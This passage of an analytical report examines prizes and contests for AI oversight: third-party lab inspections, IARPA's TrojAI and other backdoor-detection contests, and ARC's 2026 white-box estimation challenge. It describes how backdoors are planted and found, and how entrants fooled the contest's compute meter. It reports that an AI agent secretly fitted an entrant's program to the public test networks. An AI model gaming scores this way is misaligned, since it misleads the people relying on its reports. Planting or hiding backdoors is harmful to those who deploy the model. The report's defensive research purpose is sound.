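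The ISPA arrangement could still improve the choice of inspector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside firms they choose. Under ISPA the supervisor starts the process, but the laboratory has to consent and may well refuse a supervisor with a reputation for severity.

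Help from a second laboratory could also make inspectors less dependent on the company they inspect. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A competitor could supply a different model and its own computing power. At $400,000 an inspection, even the minimum prize of $5 million would cover model access for 12 inspections, though not the staff.

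But a laboratory might exaggerate a rival's faults, or go easy on a rival that is due to inspect it next. Making the inspecting laboratory the supervisor's contractor should help, because the supervisor decides what goes into the report. The supervisor may lack the technical knowledge to notice when its contractor has overlooked something, though.

The supervisor's independence may also be in question. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have already been attacked for their close ties to the effective altruism movement. Several likely supervisors also receive money from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a 2026 recommendation of at least $775,000 from him for METR, and smaller sums for Apollo Research and FAR AI. Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic, one of the laboratories that might inspect or be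 inspected. None of this shows that an inspection would be biased, but SFC could avoid some suspicion by letting people with no financial connection to Tallinn choose the winners.

SFC could pay more for inspections that establish more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. They argue that auditors need secure access to information that companies do not publish, and that audits should cover how companies use models internally. A small payment for a basic audit and a much larger one for a high-level audit would give supervisors a reason to demand better access. An independent party would have to decide which level an audit had reached.

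SFC could also pay for each serious weakness that a second team confirms. In the earlier example, suppose it paid $1 million per inspection plus $500,000 for each confirmed weakness. If a thorough inspection found four weaknesses and a superficial one found none, the supervisor would keep $1 million from the first and $500,000 from the second. But a well-run laboratory might have few weaknesses to find, and a badly run one would have more reason to refuse inspection. Supervisors might also split one problem into several to collect more money. SFC could reduce these problems by paying a reasonable fee for careful work that finds nothing, and by holding back part of each bonus until the laboratory fixes the weakness.

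## Contests to find backdoors planted in neural networks

Someone inspecting an AI laboratory cannot know how many weaknesses its models have. Contest organisers can avoid this problem by planting the flaws. They have most often used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might read traffic signs correctly until someone puts a small red sticker on a stop sign, and then misread it as a speed-limit sign. Ordinary tests miss this unless the test images include the sticker.

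The largest series of these contests was TrojAI, which started in 2020. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran it because it was concerned about organisations that use models built by someone else and cannot check the training data. It hired several research teams to build detectors and let outsiders compete with them on a public leaderboard. TrojAI was a challenge competition, but IARPA paid for the work through research contracts instead of a prize.

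### How TrojAI tested the detectors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models that the organisers trained for 27 contest rounds. About half had backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In the early rounds, the organisers made training pictures by placing a traffic sign over a street scene. They added a coloured polygon to some of the pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign without changing the label, so the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. Some later triggers worked only in one part of the picture, and others changed the colours of the whole image, like an Instagram filter.

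Entrants received some of each round's models, labelled as clean or backdoored, to develop their detectors. The rest stayed on a government computer. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which the standards agency NIST ran on the hidden models with the internet disconnected. This sealed evaluation prevented people from inspecting the hidden models by hand, since the aim was to build a tool that works automatically.

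Sealed evaluation made more work for the teams. Research code often needs its author nearby to fix it, and these programs had to run alone on a machine the team could not see. Teams could make an official attempt about every 12 hours. NIST supplied a template and a separate server where they could first check that a program ran. For a result to count officially, the program had to include a way to retrain it on new models, so that others could adapt it after the contest.

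NIST divided the hidden models into a test set and a holdout set. Teams saw their scores on the test set, and NIST used the holdout set to check whether they had tuned their detectors to the test set. It also gave entrants fewer labelled models to learn from in later rounds, going from 1,000 in the first round to two in one of the last.

NIST also had to change its scoring rule. It first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the same penalty that Facebook used in its deepfake contest under the name log loss. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of having a backdoor received a penalty of 6.9, while one that gave it a 90 percent chance received only 2.3, although both were wrong. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported.

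In one round, a team limited its detector to two possible answers and got the best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another of its entries had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones, with an ROC-AUC of 0.992 compared with the first entry's 0.958. Cross-entropy was the official score, so the entry that was worse at telling them apart ranked higher, although accurate probabilities are useful to whoever runs a detector. The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

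### Two ways to find a backdoor

The teams settled on two kinds of methods: examining the numbers inside a model without running it (weight analysis) and trying to reconstruct the trigger (trigger inversion).

In a typical weight analysis, a team calculates simple statistics for each layer of every labelled model, such as the layer's largest weight, its average weight and measures of its overall structure. The team trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from backdoored ones, then runs it on the hidden models. One such detector processed a whole round of small malware classifiers in about ten minutes.

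Detection can work because a backdoor leaves traces. If a trigger is meant to make the model classify any picture as a speed-limit sign, the model has to classify a much wider range of inputs as speed-limit signs than as anything else. In many networks, the final layer's weights for that class then have an unusually large sum.

Another version compares individual weights across models. This is difficult because a network's internal units have no fixed order, so the 500th weight in one model may do a different job from the 500th in another. To address this, one team sorted each layer's weights by size. On small digit-reading networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of traffic-sign models, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81, probably because those models had started from the same published network, so their units already lined up.

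Trigger inversion on an image classifier goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs.
2. Put a random patch on clean pictures of stop signs, and calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's confidence that it sees a speed-limit sign.
3. Adjust the patch repeatedly to raise that confidence, while keeping the patch small.
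4. Repeat for other pairs of classes, and flag the model if a small patch changes its answer unusually reliably.

A model with 20 classes has 380 such pairs, so the search is slow. Researchers at Purdue University and their partners cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent by spending most of it on pairs where the patch was shrinking quickly. Existing methods took about 50 hours to scan a model that locates several objects in one picture, but the contest allowed ten minutes. The same group cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the parts of the picture where the patch seemed to have an effect.

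Text needs a different technique because a word cannot be changed gradually. The Purdue group represented each unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. These probabilities can be adjusted a little at a time until they favour a few likely trigger words.

Three rounds allow a rough comparison of the two families:

| Round | Best reported weight analysis (ROC-AUC) | Best reported trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
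|---|---|---|
| Object location, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object location, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The August 2022 round used two network architectures and one image dataset. The February 2023 round used several of each, and weight analysis did much worse. This is to be expected, because weight analysis learns from examples what backdoored models look like, and those examples need to resemble the models it is used on. Trigger inversion depends less on examples. It also produces a patch that a person can try on the model, whereas weight analysis produces only a probability.

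### Detectors built for one round

Sealed evaluation prevents teams from studying the hidden models, but NIST had made those models the same way as the labelled ones. A detector could therefore do well by learning the habits of the people who planted the backdoors. Reese and colleagues report two tests of how much this had happened.

The first analysis compared detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets of one image round. Detectors often did better on the training models, so teams had fitted them too closely to those examples. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions seem to have done little harm. Roelofs and colleagues found the same on Kaggle.

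In the second test, NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models. The results were much less reassuring. These are for the best entries from one of the strongest teams, a group from the company Perspecta and Purdue and Rutgers universities:

| Detector built for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
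| December 2020 | Good | Good | Not good |
| February 2021 | Good | Fair | Good |

Reese and colleagues count this as progress, because the team's later detectors worked on more rounds. But by February 2021 the team had the August and December models to practise on. A buyer would want to know whether a detector works on models its builders have not seen, and the detectors from the first two rounds mostly failed on the February models. All three rounds involved image classification, so the distribution shift between them was fairly mild.

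Some later detectors did better. One team built a detector for software agents that move around a grid and are meant to avoid lava. It scored 0.99 on the original task and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a version with randomised layouts. The detector looked for agents that showed no aversion to lava, which is a sign of a backdoor whatever the trigger is.

The report concludes that many detectors handled different network designs and source data well but were extremely sensitive to other factors, such as how long the organisers had trained a model, the trigger's characteristics and the amount of noise.

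### Perfect scores on 12 language models

In April 2024 the organisers ran a round on language models. Models of this size are expensive to produce, so the training and test sets had only 12 models each. Four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0.

The number of possible triggers in text is enormous, so the Purdue group searched for the planted response instead. A model that has memorised a fixed response will tend to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. The group's program tried each word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and followed the most likely continuations across many ordinary prompts. It flagged the model if the probability of each next word stayed unusually high. In the group's own tests on 125 language models, the program had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98.

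The round was easier than the organisers had intended because they had trained the models on exact phrases, and the models memorised the triggers as well as the responses. For example, if a trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model would supply the last two words whenever it was given "mercury". For later work, the organisers planted responses with no fixed wording. One model answered the user's question properly and then advertised an invented product.

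To be included in the official set, a backdoored model also had to give the planted response more than 95 percent of the time when the trigger was present. The organisers then tested the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that fell short of this threshold. Their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

Both results come from very few models. If six of the 12 are clean, a detector that guesses at random has only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all the backdoored models above all the clean ones, so random guessing is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. But the detectors may still be imperfect, since one that misjudges one model in ten has a 28 percent chance of making no mistakes on 12. The low scores are just as imprecise. With the same split, random guessing typically gives an ROC-AUC between 0.16 and 0.84, so a detector that scored 0.5 might have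 some real skill.

A similar test on question-answering models had a different result. The official round accepted backdoors that scored at least 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute ran every submitted detector on weaker backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. This suggests that weak backdoors are not always harder to find. The language-model detectors may have depended on strong memorisation in a way the earlier ones did not.

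### Clean models that looked backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. Their counts for the first 12 rounds total 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7 percent, with individual rounds ranging from 1 to 14 percent.

In some rounds, many of these models had been through more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs designed to fool it. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections the organisers used. No single feature explained the errors in every round, and many models with the same features caused no errors.

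An experiment on traffic-sign models points to another cause. Researchers designed small patches to make the models misread signs. After they excluded the patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the rest worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. Trigger inversion searches for this kind of patch, so it will sometimes find one in a clean model.

The Purdue group reduced such errors by adding another check. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian, the program tests whether the patch relies on ordinary differences between their faces. If so, the program classifies the patch as natural. The check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

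Whether these cases are errors depends on what the detector is for. A sticker that makes a clean model misread a stop sign is dangerous even if nobody planned it. TrojAI counted such a finding as a mistake because the task was to detect planted backdoors, but the organizers of an oversight contest might want to reward it.

### What the programme produced

TrojAI also ran contests in removing backdoors, and the results for language models were discouraging. For a backdoored model, the score was the share of the backdoor's effect that the entrant removed, multiplied by the share of the model's general ability that remained. For a clean model, the score was just the second share. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The organisers' sample program scored 0.45 and the best entry 0.52. Removal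 worked much better on image classifiers, where one method scored at least 0.94.

Reese and colleagues conclude that sealed evaluation was crucial. They also found that combining detectors from several teams was more accurate than combining detectors from one team, which gives sponsors a reason to support more than one approach. But the gains from combining detectors did not always carry over to the holdout models.

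There is little sign that engineers have adopted the detectors. The TrojAI report's section on commercial and governmental impact discusses the danger of backdoors but names no organisation that uses a TrojAI tool. Its summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is hard to reconcile with the four perfect scores unless one gives little weight to the round that produced them. The clearest product is the collection of models, which other researchers can use to test new methods.

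The organisers had also hoped that more outsiders would enter. At most 31 teams took part in any round, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026).

### Contests to identify the trigger

A detector that only indicates whether a network has a backdoor gives an engineer little to act on. In some public contests, entrants have been asked to find the trigger itself.

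The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used language models with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful responses. Entrants knew all the responses and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could examine the weights but not change them, and had two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

Entries received two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how reliably the proposed triggers produced the harmful response, and the other, called recall, measured how closely they matched the wording of the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first score was much easier to raise. The best recall was about 0.16, roughly what an entrant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers.

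The searches failed on recall because many strings that nobody had planted also produce the response, and a program that adjusts words until the response appears will usually stop at one of these. Final rankings averaged the two scores, so an entry that forced every response but scored only 0.16 on recall would have received a respectable-looking 0.58 despite identifying almost none of the planted triggers. Publishing the random-sentence baseline beside the rankings would have made this problem obvious.

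The result is consistent with the perfect scores in TrojAI, where a detector only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor and could do so by finding the response. In the 2023 challenge, the response was public and entrants had to find the trigger.

Another contest tested whether a tool helps people recognise a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley face, some were styles, such as making the whole picture look like elephant skin, and the rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork. People looked at pictures produced by an interpretability tool and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, they chose correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

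A conference on machine-learning security held a contest in 2024 to beat that figure. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one team did so, using an improved version of an earlier method that generates patches. Because entrants already knew the 12 triggers and could adjust their tools until the pictures looked right, the organisers kept four more triggers secret. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one, a spoon.

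The runner-up's success depended heavily on the type of trigger. With its pictures, people recognised the clownfish patch 92 percent of the time and the sandwich 88 percent. Recognition averaged 59 percent for patches, 63 percent for objects and 12.5 percent for styles, exactly what guessing would give. The overall average was 45 percent, below the old record. People had the most trouble with the style triggers even though those backdoors were among the strongest, working at least 82 percent of the time when triggered, while the object backdoors worked less than half the time.

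The European Space Agency ran a contest in 2025 on models that forecast spacecraft readings. The agency updates such models regularly, and an attacker might slip false data into an update. Kotowski and colleagues explain that engineers need to see the suspicious pattern because an odd reaction may come from a genuine manoeuvre or a change in the spacecraft's surroundings.

The organisers supplied one clean model and 45 backdoored versions. Each backdoored version had a different pattern that it repeated in its forecast when the pattern appeared in the data. Entrants had to reconstruct these patterns, and the organisers scored them on the average difference between their reconstructions and the originals. The organisers published a baseline program at the start so everyone could see what a simple method achieved.

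This setting was easier than most of TrojAI's. Entrants knew how long each pattern was and roughly how the backdoor behaved. They could also compare each model with its clean parent, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier. But the agency checking an update would have the previous version, so the comparison is realistic.

The contest attracted 217 teams with prizes of $600, $300 and $100, which came to less than $5 per team. Entrants uploaded a file of answers to Kaggle, which is far less work than packaging software for a sealed test. This probably helps explain why the contest drew so many more entrants than TrojAI, although Kaggle also has a large audience. However, organizers cannot tell from a file of answers whether a program found the patterns or a person worked them out by hand.

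### Are planted backdoors a fair test?

Casper and colleagues argue that finding planted backdoors is "a basic sanity check" for an interpretability tool, though they accept that many real bugs are probably different. Contest organisers know the trigger, so they can tell whether a tool's explanation is right.

TrojAI provides some evidence for the objection. Its organisers selected models whose backdoors worked well, so the contests contained unusually clear cases. How they planted a backdoor also affected how easy it was to find. In one experiment, researchers fitted simple classifiers to language models' internal activity to tell when a backdoor was active. The best classifiers averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the organisers had trained the response to come straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A high score may therefore reflect the organisers'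 choice of method as much as the tool's ability.

Contest organisers cannot easily obtain examples of harmful behaviour that arose naturally in training. TrojAI's researchers tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI agent behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. They trained agents in environments that rewarded such a change, but none developed it. The researchers could easily plant the behaviour, however, so a contest to detect it would have had to use planted examples.

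Planted backdoors have already been useful as a minimum test. Casper and colleagues tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer. They gave the tools pictures that contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have. Most of the tools still struggled to do better than a program that traces the edges of objects. This is a serious concern for anyone hoping to debug models with them, but it isn't a fair reason to reject a tool built for something else, such as measuring how certain a model is.

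Passing the test is much weaker evidence, as the language-model round showed. Organisers could make a pass stronger evidence by planting backdoors in several ways and reserving at least one method, and some weaker backdoors, for the final. TrojAI had more than 28,000 leftover models, some surplus and others not accurate enough for the official rounds, so part of the material for a harder final already existed.

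## The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest in predicting networks from their weights

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether powerful AI systems are safe, started a contest to predict the average output of a small neural network from its weights. The organisers get the right answer by running the network about a billion times, so a computer can score every entry. In earlier backdoor contests, the organisers had to plant a flaw to know the right answer, and ARC's earlier prize for written proposals relied on people's judgement.

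ARC runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests. The two paid rounds offered $150,000 between them.

### The task

In the first two rounds, each network took a list of 256 numbers. Every layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and replaces negative results with zero. The organisers draw the weights at random and never train the network. An entrant's program receives the weights and a fixed computing budget, and has to estimate the average value of each number in the last layer when the network's inputs are random noise.

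The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. One run of a 32-layer network takes about 4.2 million arithmetic operations (2 × 256² × 32). The budget for such a network was 272 billion operations, enough for about 65,000 runs. The organisers' reference answers used roughly 15,000 times as much computing.

A white-box method would instead calculate the averages from the weights. The contest allows both, so sampling is a built-in baseline.

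ARC eventually wants to find out whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testers could try the system in a huge number of situations, but a capable system might recognise a test and behave well. Calculating its behaviour from its weights would avoid that problem. That calculation is hard even for tiny trained networks, so ARC is starting with networks that have random weights and hopes to later adapt the methods to each step of training.

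### Why more sampling does not raise the score

AIcrowd's *scoring model* multiplies an entry's error by the share of the budget it used, with a floor of 10 percent:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, compute used / budget)

Lower scores are better. Suppose one run costs c operations and its output has variance V. Averaging n runs gives a squared error of V/n and uses cn operations. With a budget of B, the score is V/n × cn/B, which simplifies to Vc/B. The number of runs cancels out. If a sampler that spends the whole budget has an error of 1, its scores look like this:

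| Share of budget used | Error | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One entrant tested this by running the same estimator with 4,096 samples and then with eight times as many. The error fell by a factor of 7.7, close to the predicted eight.

A sampler can improve its score only by reducing the compute or the noise of each run. A formula whose error doesn't depend on compute should use 10 percent of the budget or less. Using more than that improves the score only when error falls faster than compute rises. One Phase 1 method had an error proportional to 1/compute^1.2, according to James Henry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). Raising that method's compute from 10 to 100 percent of the budget would cut its error by a factor of 16 and its score by 37 percent.

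The flat stretch gave everyone a known score to beat, which DARPA's bug-repair contest had lacked. In the forum thread *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, the organisers pointed out that this limit applies only to sampling. A much better score is therefore not in itself evidence of cheating.

### Three rounds and three kinds of network

| Round | Network | Budget (operations) | Closed | Prizes for score | Prize for ideas |
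|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 wide, 8 layers | 68 billion | June | None | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 layers | 272 billion | 10 August | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 2.2 trillion | 17 October | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $20,000 |

The budget was enough for about 65,000 plain runs in every round. The organisers also offered awards of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions to the contest itself, such as bug reports.

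The unpaid warm-up exposed faults in the grading system. Its preliminary check used a budget of 10 billion operations instead of 68 billion, so it rejected valid entries. According to AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, the organisers fixed this and regraded nine submissions. They later rescored every entry after changing how they measured time.

The best warm-up entries were mostly variants of ARC's own white-box method. That method loses accuracy as networks get deeper, so the organisers quadrupled the number of layers for Phase 1 to make room for new ideas (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Sampling did best in Phase 1. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make white-box methods more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

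After each phase, AIcrowd reruns up to two entries per team on newly generated networks, and these reruns, not the public leaderboard, decide the prizes. AIcrowd had hoped to finish the Phase 1 reruns before Phase 2 began on 18 August, but they were still in progress that day. An entrant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the Phase 2 winners. The scores below come from the public leaderboard or from entrants' write-ups, so the final rankings may differ.

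### What worked

ARC's white-box method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of the random input, including the mean of each number and how the numbers vary together. It calculates how the first layer changes that description, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. More elaborate versions also track how lopsided the distributions become. The network replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes an exact description too complicated to calculate, so the method approximates, and the errors build up over many layers.

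With 32 layers, the errors were too large. According to Henry's census, entrant Hyojun Kwon found that the benefit of ARC's more elaborate version fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another entrant's write-up, describes replacing a white-box estimator with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

These are some of the Phase 1 scores:

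| Entry | Approach | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 |
| Team SOX | Concentrating on uncertain neurons | 1.55 |
| konstantin_baltsat | Evenly spread inputs | 1.44 |
| Team Puffi, for the score prize | Structured inputs corrected by formulas | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, for the ideas prize | Cumulant propagation with fitted corrections | 16.5 |

Team SOX first used a small amount of computation to estimate which neurons would almost always output zero and which would almost always be active. It could then skip the first group and handle the second with simple algebra, leaving more computation for the neurons whose behavior was uncertain.

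The evenly spread inputs also exploit the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Two teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions, which are spread more evenly than random draws would be. These samplers use facts about the network's structure, so white-box and black-box methods are not clearly distinct.

An entrant's account gives the clearest evidence that better programming would not have been enough for the formulas to win. James Henry, a security engineer who competed as jamesrahenry and finished 133rd of 311, describes a team that replaced the approximations in the standard white-box method with their true values. Only someone who already has the answers can do this, so the result is an upper limit on how well the method can perform. That version would still have placed only about fifth.

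White-box methods did far better than sampling on the Phase 2 networks. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant-propagation entry that scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better than pure sampling's score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. That entry ranked about tenth on 10 September. The leading entry scored twice as well, and 504aldo did not know how it worked.

A 200-fold gap is too large to come from careful tuning. But the organisers chose the shape of the networks after seeing which methods had won, so Phase 2 doesn't show that white-box estimation is generally better. Henry compared the two approaches on networks of many sizes. Formulas won up to about 24 layers in networks 64 wide, and to more than 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. Phase 1's networks fell almost exactly where the two approaches were equal, and Phase 2's were well inside the region where formulas win.

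### Cheating the compute meter

The score depends on how much computation a program uses, so AIcrowd wrote a meter called flopscope, which replaces the standard numerical library and counts each operation. ARC warned at the start that the meter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts in the computer's memory, but the problems AIcrowd reported were subtler.

The meter counted a 64-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one, so entrants packed two small numbers into one large one and got two results from one multiplication. It also didn't count data movement, so entrants could prepare a large table of results and look them up instead of calculating them. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) says that many submissions exploited each of these flaws.

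A third flaw let programs do more computation outside the meter than AIcrowd counted. Phase 1 allowed entrants to use other software, and AIcrowd counted 100 billion operations for each second it ran. That was roughly what one processor core could do, but each program had 16 virtual processors. Some teams bundled their own compiled mathematics libraries to take advantage of this. AIcrowd checked a random sample of entries and found that the vast majority had not.

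AIcrowd changed how it counted computation, limited outside code to one core and regraded the affected entries. The changes also worsened scores for entrants who had done nothing wrong, because ordinary numerical code uses 64-bit numbers by default. One white-box entry, described in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, went from a score of 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to a worse 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, although its method was the same.

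An entrant replied that the loophole was smaller but still open. A modern core can do 150 to 200 billion operations a second on this kind of work, so the rules still undercounted computing outside the meter by a third to a half. The organisers could have counted it at a higher rate, but they answered a similar complaint in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?* by saying that this would penalise honest entrants for routine work such as handling data. For Phase 2 they prohibited calculation outside the meter and allowed 0.4 seconds per network for routine work. This was easier to enforce than Phase 1's rule, but it required rewriting some Phase 1 programs.

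Entrants found many of the faults themselves. Henry describes one who found that one operation's additions were not counted against the budget, which roughly doubled the effective budget. The entrant used this to reach the top ten, then disclosed it, reported it to the organisers and declared the score invalid. In what seems to be a separate case, williawa warned in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides* that the top submission exploited a fault, and asked how to retract the submission. AIcrowd replied that nobody could retract a submission but that it would rescore the affected ones.

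Until it did, the leaderboard did not reliably show everyone else where they stood. Someone in the same thread complained that they couldn't tell whether a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ was outside the top 20 or the best honest score in the contest.

AIcrowd said it would not disqualify anyone just for finding a flaw, but would disqualify entries that deliberately hid computation from the meter. Bug reports also counted towards the smaller awards. These rules give people a reason to report flaws, but someone who finds one near the deadline might still do better by keeping quiet and hoping to win $25,000.

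### Tuning to the public networks

AIcrowd ran each Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. Some entries detected public networks by their identification numbers or names. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance.

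The rules allowed this, but it should not help anyone win, because the prizes depend on new networks. Unusually for a contest, AIcrowd can generate as many random networks as it needs, whereas Facebook had to film actors or collect videos to make a new test. AIcrowd planned to use enough networks to tell close competitors apart.

The 50 public networks were also unusually easy. An entrant drew 20,000 random sets from the larger published collection, and only 0.19 percent were at least as easy. A method tuned to the public networks may therefore do worse on an ordinary set, even if its author never tried to memorise them.

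For much of Phase 1, two entries had scores about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. Other entrants had worked out how accurate each known approach could be and ruled them all out as explanations, along with simple memorisation of the public networks. Henry reports that the organisers removed both entries in the final public rescore, and that one of the entrants responsible reappeared in the middle of the rankings.

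The evidence for the removals is Henry's account, which is consistent with AIcrowd's general warning about disqualification but doesn't establish what the two teams had done. The outside analysis seems to have been right, but such reasoning can only cover known methods, so a real breakthrough would have looked equally suspicious until its author explained it.

### One prize for the score and another for ideas

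The two kinds of prize serve different purposes. ARC wants methods that use a network's structure, but the best scores in Phase 1 came from improved sampling, so a score prize alone would have rewarded better samplers.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say the prize for ideas goes to whatever most improves ARC's understanding of white-box estimation. ARC puts less value on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can interpret. It expected to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the new idea that had improved performance most. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that ARC planned to review roughly the top ten entries. A good idea with a poor score might therefore not get much attention. Team Puffi's white-box entry scored 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry.

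In Phase 1, multiplying a simple white-box method's answers by about 0.992 cut the error by two-thirds. Two teams found almost the same number by trial and error, but Henry's census lists deriving it as an open problem. A prize based on scores would reward the discovery immediately, but an explanation of the number would probably be more useful to ARC, because it might show what to do with a different kind of network.

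ARC allocated 80 percent of the main prize money to scores and 20 percent to ideas, even though it mainly wants ideas. The score prize gave people a reason to build good samplers, and ARC needs to know if white-box methods cannot beat them.

The score prize also encouraged secrecy. One entrant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than the entrant's own, almost none of which included an explanation. The winners of the main prizes have to release their code, but other teams can keep their methods private, even if they are better than the published ones. Even so, about 20 participants published their findings in Phase 1. Keenan Pepper generated half a million random networks with reference answers and gave them away during the contest, and several competitors relied on them.

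### Entries written by AI

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and required them to disclose how they used them. Henry found that in nearly every late Phase 1 write-up, AI agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor during the contest. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author.

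An automatic score suits agents, which can try a change, measure it and try again. But an agent can also game the score without its user knowing. One entrant became suspicious when a score suddenly improved, asked a second model to check, and learned that the first had fitted the program to the public test networks. An entrant who hadn't checked would have submitted the program in good faith. This entrant banned the practice and added checks.

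Agents also reduce the work each attempt takes. Phase 1 offered only about $160 in prize money for each of its 311 entrants, and a team could submit 50 times a day. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model of a contest without limits on attempts, a lower cost per attempt makes each team keep trying until it gets a better result. The organisers still had to run all the submissions, and they cut the limit to ten a day in Phase 2.

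Copying also became easy after 504aldo, who directed Claude to write the entire entry, published the code five weeks before Phase 2 closed. A commenter soon counted 13 identical submissions from other accounts. Another entrant changed one constant in the code, improved the score by 3.5 percent and climbed 14 places. 504aldo was pleased, but a contest that pays only for scores gives most people little reason to share their code.

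The published work was more useful than the copied score might suggest. It included 25 failed ideas, with a measurement for each. When another team tested one of 504aldo's central claims and got a different result, the two sides worked out that they had measured different quantities. In the process, 504aldo found and corrected a mislabelled result. ARC had asked for this kind of care, telling entrants to mark any unchecked explanation from a language model.

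An explanation can easily be wrong if nobody tests it. One Phase 1 team designed its program around a learned component that used 61 percent of the computing, but deleting the component barely changed the results. Judges of a prize for ideas could require entrants to remove each supposedly important part and measure the effect, which takes little work.

### Would the methods work on trained networks?

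Several people objected that random networks are the wrong target. Training creates the behaviour an overseer would worry about, and a formula that relies on randomness might fail as soon as training begins. The objection is serious because the best methods depended on special features of these networks, such as the output doubling when the input doubles.

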